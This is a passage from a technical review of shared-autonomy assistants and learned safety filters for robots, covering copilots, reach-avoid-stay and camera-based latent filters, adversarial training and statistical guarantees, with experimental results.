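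McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, argue that interventions aren't bad in themselves and that only unnecessary ones should be penalized. Their method, interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), begins with an expert program trained to do the task. A second network, the copilot, learns from the expert's recorded actions without being given the goal. The copilot adds noise to the pilot's command, then removes the noise in a way that moves the command closer to what the expert might have done.

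IDA uses the copilot's action u_copilot only if

Q_expert(x, u_copilot | goal) > Q_expert(x, u_human | goal) for every possible goal

Suppose the lander could be heading for any of nine sites. If the copilot's action is better for eight of them and the pilot's is better for the ninth, the pilot keeps control. If the pilot is about to flip the craft over, the copilot's action is better for all nine and replaces the pilot's completely. The rule has no setting for how often to intervene, and it doesn't minimize the change to the pilot's action.

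Eight people played Lunar Lander alone, with a copilot that was always active, and with IDA, without being told which condition was which. They landed at the right site in 14 percent of solo flights, 68.2 percent with the constant copilot and 91.7 percent with IDA. They also felt more in control with IDA than with the constant copilot. But they crashed in 8.2 percent of flights with IDA, compared with 3.6 percent with the constant copilot. The constant copilot often prevented any landing, and 13.8 percent of its flights ran out of time.

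McMahan and colleagues also compared their rule with the kind of penalty Tan's group proposed, using simulated pilots and the same type of network. When the pilot sometimes acted at random, the success rate was 83 percent with their rule and 58 percent with the penalty.

### When a safe command looks like a mistake

A task critic can reject a safe command. Suppose a critic has learned to help drivers park close to a wall, and a driver brakes 30 m away from it to let a passenger out. The critic gives driving forward a score of 100, braking 30 and the worst action 0. Under Reddy and colleagues' rule with α = 0.6, an action must score at least 40, so the assistant overrides the driver's braking. A safety critic would score full braking highest.

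The task critic is working correctly in this example, because braking is a poor way to park by the wall and the critic scores commands only on that task. It would treat an expert's unfamiliar technique the same way if its training had never shown that the technique works. A task critic can also let a dangerous command through, because progress can offset risk in a sum of rewards.

IDA's rule leaves an unusual command alone only if the command suits at least one of the candidate goals. A pilot who wants to hover and look at the ground is not trying to reach any of the nine landing sites. If descending scores better than hovering for every site, the copilot takes over.

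But IDA can help even when the goals it uses aren't exactly right. McMahan and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robot arm, using made-up targets based on where the arm might move next. An erratic simulated pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 2.9 with IDA using the made-up targets, and 3.3 with IDA using the real set of possible targets.

### Small corrections at every step

The newest task assistance no longer keeps interventions rare. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built a "residual copilot" that adds a learned correction to every command an operator sends to a robot arm. Training rewards the copilot for finishing the task and penalizes large corrections. Measured by the number of interventions, this is about as intrusive as assistance can be, but each correction is meant to be small.

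The copilot trains in simulation, so it needs a simulated operator. Sha's team made one from less than five minutes of recorded human control. At each point, their program finds recorded commands similar to the current one, picks one of the closest and replays the next few commands from that recording. It adds noise so that the copilot also learns to handle commands slightly different from the recorded ones.

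Sixteen people then used the copilot on a real arm. Twelve novices fitted a gear onto a shaft or a peg into a hole, and four experienced operators screwed a nut onto a bolt. The parts had less than a millimetre of clearance. Success rates rose, by up to 30 percent for the nut, and people generally finished faster. They also reported less effort and more satisfaction. For the peg, the copilot held the gripper in a good position above it and let the operator decide when to grasp it.

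These are strong results for work that is hard to do by remote control, but the ratings should be treated with some caution. The participants were all male students, they knew when the copilot was on, and their instructions explained how it would help. Their task also matched the copilot's training exactly.

Constant help can also get in the way of someone who doesn't need it. In simulation, a near-expert program scored 0.99 out of 1 for progress on the peg task when working alone and 0.93 with the copilot. Sha and colleagues also note that their simulated operator behaves as people did before they had a copilot, while real users may change how they work once they have one.

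### Safe but stuck

Task assistants can override harmless commands because they give too much weight to one goal. A pure safety filter can instead keep a robot safe in a way that makes the task impossible, because its definition of failure doesn't include leaving the task unfinished.

*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a filter that also protects the robot's ability to reach a target and stay there. In the main example, a four-legged robot must jump across a 25 cm gap. An automated policy only commands the robot to walk towards the far side, and the filter has to turn those commands into a crouch, a jump and a safe landing.

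The filter uses a second margin, ℓ(x), which is zero or more when the robot is in the target and negative when it is outside. From the two margins, the researchers build two values. The first is the stay value:

V_stay(x) = min{ g(x), ℓ(x), max over u of V_stay(f(x,u)) }

V_stay is the ordinary safety value, except that leaving the target also counts as failure. If V_stay is zero or more, the robot is in the target and can stay there safely forever.

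The second value measures whether the robot can get to such a state:

V_reach(x) = min{ g_reach(x), max{ V_stay(x), max over u of V_reach(f(x,u)) } }

The inner maximum is high if the robot has already arrived somewhere it can stay, or if its next action can bring it closer to arriving. The margin g_reach(x) = min{ g(x), max{ −ℓ(x), V_stay(x) } } is negative if the robot has failed, or if it is inside the target but can't stay there. (The full equations also assume the worst disturbance within a stated limit.)

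Suppose the car has to park within 5 m of the wall. If it enters the parking zone at 10 m/s, it reaches the target and then hits the wall. A filter that only checks for safe arrival would count this as a success. The stay value rules it out, because the car can stop inside the zone only if it enters at about 7 m/s or less.

The program trains the stay critic first and then uses it to train the reach critic. While the robot operates, the filter applies the action closest to the command among those that preserve enough of V_reach. Once the robot reaches a state where it can stay, the filter switches to V_stay.

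With exact values, the filter keeps the target reachable from almost every state in which the task can still succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach it. For example, a car stopped 30 m from the wall can still drive up and park, so the filter may let it stay there for as long as the driver likes.

### The gap and the racetrack

Oh and colleagues compared the filter with an avoid-only filter, which considers only safety, and a reach-avoid filter, which also considers arrival but not what happens next. All three filters corrected the same walking policy in 1,000 simulated attempts each, while a trained adversary pushed the robot's body with forces of up to 30 newtons. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulated two-lap races per filter with small cars. In the races, an automated planner gave the commands, and the target was to be at least one car length ahead of the opponent.

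| Filter | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | 0.8% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Reach-avoid | 87.4% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 3.6 |
| Reach-avoid-stay | 89.7% | 86.9% | 98.0% | 9.6 |

The avoid-only filter kept the walking robot safe in 85.6 percent of attempts but almost never got it across. In the paper's illustrated example, the robot's hind legs stayed on the starting side. On the track, the same kind of filter kept the car stuck behind a slower opponent.

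The reach-avoid filter got the robot over the gap but often let it fall on landing. In the races, the car using this filter sometimes passed an opponent and then collided, or lost the lead again and competed for it in a way that slowed both cars. It averaged 116 seconds for two laps, compared with 111 seconds for the car that stayed behind and 97 seconds for the car using the reach-avoid-stay filter.

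The new filter still failed in about 13 percent of the jumps, because the proof assumes exact values and the robot used learned ones. The researchers also show a real robot making the jump and landing safely, but give no success rate for the hardware.

### What the filter assumes about the operator's goal

An avoid-only filter can serve an operator whose plans are unknown, but a reach-avoid-stay filter needs a target in advance and enforces it as a safety rule. This is easy to justify when an engineer wrote the policy that issues the commands and knows its purpose. When a person is at the controls, the filter's designer must assume that the person wants to reach the target and stay there.

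The second assumption could be more troublesome. An operator might walk the robot across the gap, look around and decide to go back. The filter would treat the return as a failure and try to prevent it. It would also try to stop a racing driver from letting a teammate past, because it forbids giving up the lead once the car has secured it. The filter is less restrictive before the robot reaches the target, but it would still block a harmless detour if the robot could not reach the target afterward.

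Even if the filter makes the minimal correction at every step, choosing the closest action that passes, the robot may still do something quite different from what the operator asked, as when a walking command turns into a jump. Neither experiment included a human operator, so neither tested whether people would welcome this as skilled help or find it alarming.

The operator could select the target and cancel it at any time, and an avoid-only filter would take over after a cancellation. This would be simpler than having the software infer the target from the operator's commands, and a wrong guess would make the filter block good commands as if they were dangerous. Each target would need its own pair of values, or critics trained with the target as an input.

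## Constraints learned from camera images

The margin functions so far have mostly been distances that an engineer could write down. Nobody can write one for spilling an open bag of sweets, because it would need the position of every sweet and equations for how the sweets, the soft bag, the gripper and the table push on one another. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether the sweets have spilled. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy use judgements of this kind to build what they call a latent safety filter.

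### A world model in place of a simulator

The filter learns three things that a designer would normally supply:

- An encoder compresses the latest camera images into a latent state z, a long list of numbers whose meanings nobody chose.
- A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. The encoder and the transition model together form a world model.
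- A classifier g(z) gives a negative number if the images show a failure and a positive one if they don't. It serves as the margin function.

For the bag of Skittles, the team recorded 1,300 sequences of a robot arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled in the other 150. The team labelled the visible failures by hand. An existing image network turns the camera views into nearly 100,000 numbers per time step, far more than the half-dozen that a grid calculation can handle.

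The classifier's training penalty is max{0, δ − g(z)} for a safe image and max{0, δ + g(z)} for a failed one, where δ is a small positive constant. If δ is 0.5, a safe image that scores 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.3, and one that scores 0.5 or more gets no penalty. The same formula applies whether the bag is lying flat or about to tip, because both images are labeled "safe".

The critic then trains on runs predicted by the world model, each starting from a recorded image. At each step, the fallback policy picks an action, the transition model predicts the result, and the classifier supplies the margin. The discounted safety Bellman equation stays the same. This training causes no real spills, but the recordings must already contain some, since the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict.

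Gaps in the recordings can also make the filter too cautious. In a test with a simulated car, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a world model on recordings with no right turns. The resulting filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

### From a simulated car to spilled Skittles

The car moves at constant speed around one round obstacle and has only three state variables, so a grid calculation can give its true safe set, which provides a check on the critic. With complete recordings, the image-based critic classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. A critic given the car's exact position and heading scored 0.987. Using images therefore reduced accuracy very little here, but this result is only weak evidence about the accuracy of the critic for the Skittles bag, for which no true safe set is available.

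In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier registered a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. An automated policy then attempted the task from 50 starting positions. It toppled a block in 36 percent of runs without a filter and in 20 percent with one. A failure-probability critic trained in the same world model was much harder to tune. At a risk threshold of 0.1, 28 percent of runs ended in failure. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced failures to 22 percent, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70 percent of runs.

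On the real arm, the commands came from a policy that imitated human demonstrations. The demonstrators had lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so the policy had learned a grasp that spills an open bag. The policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, the 63.6 percent reduction that the paper reports. Fifteen runs is a small sample, though chance would rarely produce so large a gap. In three of the four remaining spills, only one Skittle fell out. The filter also did not interfere with a competent policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

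The same filter also checked commands from a person, who moved the arm with a virtual-reality controller and could handle the bag in any way. The filter blocked the sharp upward pull and slowed the sideways swing, but let the operator lift the bag freely by its open end. This qualitative test shows that the filter can work with a person at the controls, but the paper gives no spill rate for human operators and no ratings of how the filter felt.

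### Why this critic can't find the closest action

The Skittles filter is a last-resort filter, and it can prevent a spill by never letting the arm lift the bag. A closest-action filter should do better, but Nakamura and colleagues found that the existing critic was unsuitable for that kind of filter. They built a modified version called LatentCBF (latent control barrier function).

A yes-or-no classifier makes the filter correct equally late at every value of γ. Suppose the car approaching a wall had a margin of +1 until it hit the wall and −1 afterwards. When the margin was a distance, and the car was 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s, full braking, coasting and accelerating at 2 m/s² scored 20, 10 and 4.6 m. Now all three score +1, because the car can still stop after any of them. With γ = 0.7, an action needs a score of 0.7, so all three pass. An action fails only when it makes the crash unavoidable,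 which drops its score to −1.

Nakamura and colleagues relate the steepness of the safety value to the steepness of the margin. Write L_g for the margin's Lipschitz constant, which is the most it can change per unit of distance between two states, and L_V for the same constant of the safety value. L_f is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states when the robot takes the same action in both. If λ · L_f is less than 1, then

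L_V ≤ L_g · max{ 1, (1 − λ)/(1 − λ · L_f) }

The proof compares the values of two nearby states. If the current margin is the smaller term in the Bellman equation, the slope is at most L_g. If the next state's value is smaller, the slope is at most (1 − λ) · L_g + λ · L_f · L_V. Bounding L_V by this expression and solving for L_V gives the fraction.

So if the margin changes gradually, the safety value does too, as long as the bound's condition holds. An abrupt margin doesn't have to make the value abrupt, although the car example shows how it can. With the discount factor used for LatentCBF, 0.995, the condition allows one step to stretch the distance between two states by only about 0.5 percent, and a bag about to tip probably exceeds that. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions aren't guaranteed to hold in a latent space, and they use the theorem to motivate smoothing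 the margin.

To smooth it, they add a gradient penalty to the classifier's training. The program picks random points on straight lines between the latent states of safe and failed images, and at each point it adds a cost proportional to

(‖∇g(z)‖ − β)²

where ‖∇g(z)‖ is the slope of the margin and β is a small target slope. This spreads the change from safe to failed along the line instead of leaving a cliff. Another term pushes safe images above failed ones, and a third keeps the sign correct. The method needs no new labels.

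In the simulation where an automated policy steers a car between two round obstacles, the penalty cut the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 and left the classifier about as accurate as before. The closest-action filter's corrections were 45 percent smaller than those of a last-resort filter with the same smooth margin. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because smoothing had made the last-resort filter's corrections larger. The closest-action filter's corrections were about 27 percent smaller than those of a last-resort filter that used the abrupt margin.

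Even a smooth margin of this kind reflects how the network arranges images, not a distance in metres. Keeping 85 percent of it per step therefore has no plain physical meaning, and designers have to find γ by trial and error.

The other problem, which also affects the racing critic, is that the training data come from the fallback policy. A policy trained only to avoid spills may never grasp the bag, which would leave the critic with no examples of lifting it or dragging it across the table. The racing filter relies on its line search to deal with this, while LatentCBF takes half of its practice runs from the task policy. Each run lasts only eight steps because the world model's predictions become less accurate as the run gets longer.

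To test the mixed data, the researchers replayed a diagonal lift that always spilled the bag without a filter. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. A version trained without the task policy's actions moved erratically and spilled in 20 percent of trials.

In the main hardware test, an automated policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps tried to lift the bag 60 times with each filter:

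| Filter | Spilled | No spill, but no lift | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Last-resort, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Closest-action, abrupt margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so LatentCBF's only advantage was in finishing the task. With the last-resort filter, runs that would have ended in a spill stalled instead. The difference was clearest from a starting position where the policy always chose an unsafe lift. LatentCBF guided it to a safe one in all 20 runs, and the last-resort filter did so in 2. From a position that led to mixed grasps, LatentCBF succeeded in only 40 percent of runs, partly because its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations unfamiliar to the task policy.

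When the filter blocks a lift, a person can let go and take the other end of the bag, so human operators would probably stall less often than this policy did. A simulated operator built from recordings, like the one Sha and colleagues used to train their copilot, might replace human operators as the source of the mixed training data.

### Unfamiliar scenes

A camera-based filter will eventually encounter objects missing from its recordings. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy replayed an unsafe lift with different bags and backgrounds. The filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, although with the classic ones it began to intervene shortly before the spill. It probably failed because the encoder produced similar latent states for the two brands, while the transition model had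 learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

World models can also predict safe outcomes for dangerous situations that their training data doesn't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a purple rectangle. The training recordings never showed a car inside the rectangle, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe spot elsewhere on the map. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate entering the rectangle as safe.

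Their remedy is to treat ignorance as a failure. Several networks, trained from different starting weights, predict the next latent state. Their disagreement u is usually small for familiar actions and larger for strange ones. The new margin is

min{ g(z), κ · (u_max − u) }

where u_max is the largest disagreement that the filter tolerates and κ is a scaling constant. The margin turns negative if the images show a failure or if the networks disagree too much. The fallback policy therefore learns to steer back towards situations that the model can predict.

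In a simulated task, an automated policy had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 percent with the uncertainty-aware filter. But the uncertainty-aware filter was active about 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary one, and 8 percent of its runs were unfinished, compared with 1 percent.

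A person also used the filter to play Jenga with a real robot arm. It allowed careful tilting and pulling and corrected erratic moves, but again the researchers only demonstrated this and didn't measure it. They did measure how the filters performed on 50 replayed recordings of moves that had brought the tower down. The uncertainty-aware filter prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary one, though the recorded moves couldn't change in response to corrections as a player's would.

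Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the uncertainty-aware filter let the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the model's mistakes. After each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the new image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in that region. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the region widened, and the filter turned the car away in time. The filter is cautious at first, when it has few error measurements, but it can detect a mistake only if the mistake shows in the images before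 the accident. For example, an M&M's bag that moves just like a Skittles bag until the sweets start to slide would give little warning.

A filter can also be trained to prepare for bad luck. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how much oil is underneath. The training method searches for the worst next state that is still plausible under the world model, and the critic learns to account for it. In hardware tests on a robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 percent. Deciding what counts as plausible is the hard part, because a latent space contains many states that match nothing in the real world, and guarding against those would make the filter refuse almost everything.

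A simpler remedy is to collect more recordings from the place where the robot will work. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a camera-based filter to a real humanoid robot and compares obstacle avoidance before and after further training.

### Hazards that the camera misses

Some dangers don't show up on an ordinary camera. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72 °C, but an automatic controller kept the pan where it was. A filter with both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

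The camera-only filter often intervened early enough, but its fallback policy had not learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, so it left the pan on the heat after taking control. A safety filter therefore needs both a monitor that intervenes in time and a fallback policy that can prevent the failure.

Kim and colleagues fixed this without adding a sensor to the finished system. They trained the world model to reconstruct the infrared image from the ordinary one. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at less consistent temperatures.

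The other experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill only once it happens. When an automated policy tipped the full bottle, the camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper's finger, the model made that mistake only once.

Kim and colleagues then tightened each filter's threshold until both stopped 43 of 50 pours from a full bottle. At these thresholds, when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 pours and the camera-only filter allowed 9. The camera-only filter would usually stop a human operator from tipping an empty bottle, for no reason the operator could see.

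An encoder sometimes discards a danger that is visible in the image. World models learn to predict what comes next, and they can do that well while ignoring an object that seldom affects what happens. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze, where an automated planner pushed a ball towards a goal and a block stood somewhere in the way. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's world model gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

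A classifier added after the encoder cannot recover information the encoder has dropped. Mootz and colleagues measure this loss by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must not miss a recorded hazard has to block every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. The share of safe actions in such cells, which they call the overlap, was about 96 percent for the planner's world model and 45 percent for a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger.

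The filters that they ran used trained classifiers and could make finer distinctions within a cell. Mootz and colleagues set each one to miss about 2 percent of hazards:

| | Planner's world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Block collisions missed | 15% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

The second row is the most worrying, because a filter can meet its overall error target of 2 percent and still miss far more of one particular hazard. Adding safety labels when training the planner's own world model barely helped. A drawback of the separate encoder is that more of its runs ended against a wall (6 percent, compared with 1 percent). The comparison also covers only one maze.

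### Changing the constraint while the robot runs

An operator may want to forbid something that was fine an hour ago. An ordinary latent filter needs a new critic for each new constraint. With Agrawal, Seo and colleagues' *AnySafe* (2025), the operator shows the filter a picture of the unwanted outcome, such as sweets lying in one part of a table. The margin then depends on how closely the current scene resembles that picture:

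g(z) = s − similarity(z, z_picture)

Here s is the highest similarity the operator will accept. The critic receives the forbidden image as an extra input, and any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one during training, so a new constraint doesn't require retraining.

The world model's raw similarities were a poor guide to danger. In a simulated car task, the critic used them to classify states with a balanced accuracy of 76 percent, a measure that gives safe and unsafe states equal weight. Adding a network that learned which differences matter raised the accuracy to 94 percent.

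Agrawal and colleagues also had a person sweep chocolates across a real table by remote control. The filter did not intervene until the chocolates came near the forbidden region, and using a different picture changed where that region was. This test was also qualitative, but in a measured test with 30 replayed recordings, the chocolates came too close to the region less than 2 percent of the time.

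The margin in *AnySafe* still depends on measurements, because the extra network was taught what "similar" means using the coordinates of the objects in 300 recordings. That works for chocolates on a table, but it would be much harder for a bag that is about to spill. The forbidden picture must also resemble something in the world model's recordings. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues constraints given in words, so the operator would not need to find a picture, but the world model would still have to represent whatever the words describe.

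## What happens when the critic is wrong

A learned filter can enforce the right constraint and still make the wrong decision, because the critic only estimates the safety value. The filter may pass a command that leads to failure or block a safe one.

### Unsafe passes and needless blocks

Suppose the critic overrates every state of the car by 1 m. A last-resort filter then brakes at 9 m from the wall instead of 10 m, and even with full braking the car hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. If the critic underrates every state by 1 m, the filter brakes at 11 m and the car stops 1 m short of the wall, so the driver can't use the last metre of road.

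Safe commands that the critic blocks are harder to find than unsafe commands that it allows. An unsafe command ends in a crash if it is allowed, but nobody sees what a blocked command would have done. Engineers can test this in a simulator, though not on a real track, by returning to the same state, applying the blocked command once, and handing over to the fallback policy to see whether the robot crashes.

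### Why the proofs don't cover a neural network

The proof that a closest-action filter keeps the robot safe uses two facts about the exact safety value. The fallback's action scores exactly V(x), and any action that scores zero or more leads to a state whose safety value is also zero or more. Both facts follow from the safety Bellman equation, which a trained network satisfies only roughly. The network may score a command at +3 m and, a thirtieth of a second later, after the car has carried out the command, score the resulting state at −1 m.

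A small training error doesn't guarantee a small error in the safety value. Suppose the two sides of the discounted equation never differ by more than δ when the network's own scores fill both sides. Each update multiplies any remaining error by at most λ, so the scores can be wrong by up to

δ / (1 − λ)

With the racing critic's λ of 0.992, the worst-case error is 125 times the mismatch δ, so a mismatch of 5 cm can produce an error of more than 6 m. Real networks usually have much smaller errors. But training measures the mismatch only at states in the replay buffer, so it is unknown elsewhere. Discounting also makes the critic overestimate safety.

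Errors in the critic's safety estimate affect a last-resort filter most, because it waits to intervene until the estimate reaches zero. If the estimate is even slightly too high at that point, the robot has already left the safe set. A closest-action filter starts correcting while the true safety value is still positive, and it uses a new estimate at every step.

When the critic overrates everything by 1 m, a car that starts 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with a driver who never brakes, hits the wall at 3.2 m/s under the last-resort filter. With one-second steps and γ = 0.7, the closest-action filter slows the car so gradually that it takes more than eight seconds to reach the wall, and it hits at about 0.4 m/s. This advantage depends on the filter braking early. At 30 steps a second, the same γ brings the first correction forward by only about a metre, and the car hits the wall at about 3.2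 m/s with either filter.

### Training against an adversary

Even a perfect critic for a dry road gives wrong scores on a wet one. In their April 2026 paper, Oh and colleagues therefore add a disturbance d to the training. It stands for anything the designers can't predict but can put a limit on, such as a push or an error in the simulator's physics. The safety value becomes

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x,u,d)) }

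The disturbance comes after the action and can react to it. For example, suppose a robot can brace to the left or to the right, and a push can come from either side. Its margin is 5 cm if it braces correctly and −1 cm if it doesn't. If the robot knew the direction of the push in advance, it could always get 5 cm. But it has to choose first, and the worst push is the one it braced wrongly for, so the safety value is −1 cm.

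If the disturbance can weaken the car's brakes as much as the wet road did, the filter works on the wet road. But on a dry road, it prevents a driver travelling at 10 m/s from using 2.5 m of space that would have been safe.

The critic takes the disturbance as an extra input, and the closest-action filter accepts an action only if

min over d of Q(x,u,d) ≥ β(V(x))

where β(V) is the part of the safety value that must remain after the step, for example γ · V. Searching for the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long. A second network, the adversary, therefore proposes one disturbance for each state and action.

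*ISAACS* (2022) introduced this kind of training for safety filters, in which a controller learns to avoid failure and an adversary learns to cause it. Oh and colleagues let the adversary learn faster than the controller, so that it stays close to the best response to the current controller. *MAGICS* (2024) developed this method. In its hardware test, a four-legged robot stayed upright for 25 seconds while a person tugged at it with a peak force above 120 newtons. Oh and colleagues also use an adversary in their later work on jumping a gap, to prepare the robot for differences between the simulator and reality.

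An adversary trained this way has been trained only against the fallback policy, but the filter must evaluate commands from people. Oh and colleagues therefore train the adversary further against many controllers saved at different stages of several training runs. These controllers are all programs, so a person could still issue commands unlike any they produce.

The resulting guarantee is only local. It assumes that the critic's scores are correct and that no small change to the adversary's network weights would make its disturbances more harmful. Under these assumptions, a command that passes against this adversary also passes against any adversary with nearly the same weights. For example, if the adversary has learned to shove the robot's shoulder, the guarantee covers slightly different shoves, but perhaps not a pull on a hind leg.

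### Pushing a simulated quadruped

Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot whose state has 36 variables. An automated policy steered the robot while the adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons of force, at any point and in any direction. A trial failed if any corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 100 percent of the time with the closest-action filter, 38 percent with a last-resort filter and 16 percent with no filter.

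The researchers attribute the last-resort filter's poor result to errors in the networks, "amplified by the last-minute intervention". That fits the theory, and the gap is far too large to be chance, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The closest-action filter scored commands using the same adversary that delivered the pushes, so its scores already accounted for that adversary. The last-resort filter relied on a fallback policy trained with an earlier one.

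A perfect score in 50 trials shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true failure rate is below about 5.8 percent. If the failure rate is p, the chance of 50 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is still 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the robot's failure rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If one trial failed, it would take about 4,700. If a person drove the robot for ten minutes in each trial, 3,000 trials would take 500 hours, so researchers do most of this checking in simulation.

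### Adding a buffer to the threshold

The simplest protection is to require the critic's score to exceed a positive buffer instead of zero. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) describes the ideal buffer as the highest score the critic gives to any state from which the fallback policy would fail. Every state that scores higher is then safe.

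One bad estimate can make this buffer very large. If the critic gives +15 m to a single state where failure is unavoidable, the filter has to brake 15 m early everywhere. Engineers can't check every state, so in practice they estimate the buffer from samples or tune it by trial and error.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the buffer while the robot runs. They argue that a fixed buffer is unreliable where the training data were thin. After each step, their software compares the critic's score for the action with a second score computed from what the robot observed next. It records how much too high the first score was and sets the buffer to cover most of the errors so far.

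The designer chooses a target for how often an error may exceed the buffer, such as 20 percent of steps. With one experiment's settings, the allowed rate drops by 0.04 after each such miss and rises by 0.01 after each step without one, so the changes balance when one step in five is a miss. If misses accumulate, the fallback policy takes over completely.

This method guarantees only the average miss rate over a long run. It doesn't rule out a disastrous miss at any particular step or certify the fallback policy. Because the second score comes partly from the same critic, the software has little to detect if the critic overrates two successive states by the same amount.

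Huriot and colleagues tested the new filter, which uses a moving threshold, on a simulated car that had to reach goals using camera images, with an automated policy giving the commands. By the critic's own scores, 287 of every 1,000 steps were unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the strictest version of the moving one. But the number of goals the car reached per run fell from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the moving one.

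### Counting failures in simulation

Lin and Bansal's own method accepts that some states will be wrongly rated as safe and measures how many. It works as follows:

1. Choose a buffer and take all the states that score above it.
2. Draw N of these states at random, independently of one another.
3. Simulate the fallback policy from each for a fixed time, and count the failures, k.
4. Find a failure rate p high enough that k or fewer failures would be very unlikely.

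In symbols, the fourth step looks for a p that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ c

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N, and c is the accepted risk that the sample was misleading. With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the calculation for the quadruped.

In a simulated problem with three cars that must not collide, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures among 3,684,118 sampled states. That gives 90 percent confidence that at least 99.979 percent of the chosen states are safe. Their earlier method could certify a set only if the sample contained no failures. By accepting a guarantee of 99.974 percent instead of 99.999 percent, they could certify a set about 45 percent larger, which means fewer needless blocks for an operator.

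This bound can be derived from either of two statistical methods, scenario optimization or conformal prediction. Scenario optimization treats each sampled state as a constraint and calculates how much discarding k of them weakens the guarantee. Conformal prediction ranks the outcomes in a calibration sample and uses the ranking to bound the next outcome. Lin and Bansal prove that the conformal prediction approach reduces to scenario optimization.

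The guarantee assumes that the simulator is accurate, that the robot's future states come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the fallback policy controls the robot from then on. It covers only the simulated time span, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

The second assumption fits a filter poorly because the bound is an average over the whole set, while a last-resort filter always hands over control at the edge, where the critic's mistakes matter most. Suppose 0.02 percent of the states in the set are unsafe, and all of them lie in a thin band along the edge that contains 0.1 percent of the states. Then 99.98 percent of the set is safe, but one in five states in the band leads to failure.

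*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the gap between a state's learned score and the safety that the learned fallback actually achieves from that state. It also compares a group of independently trained critics with single critics.

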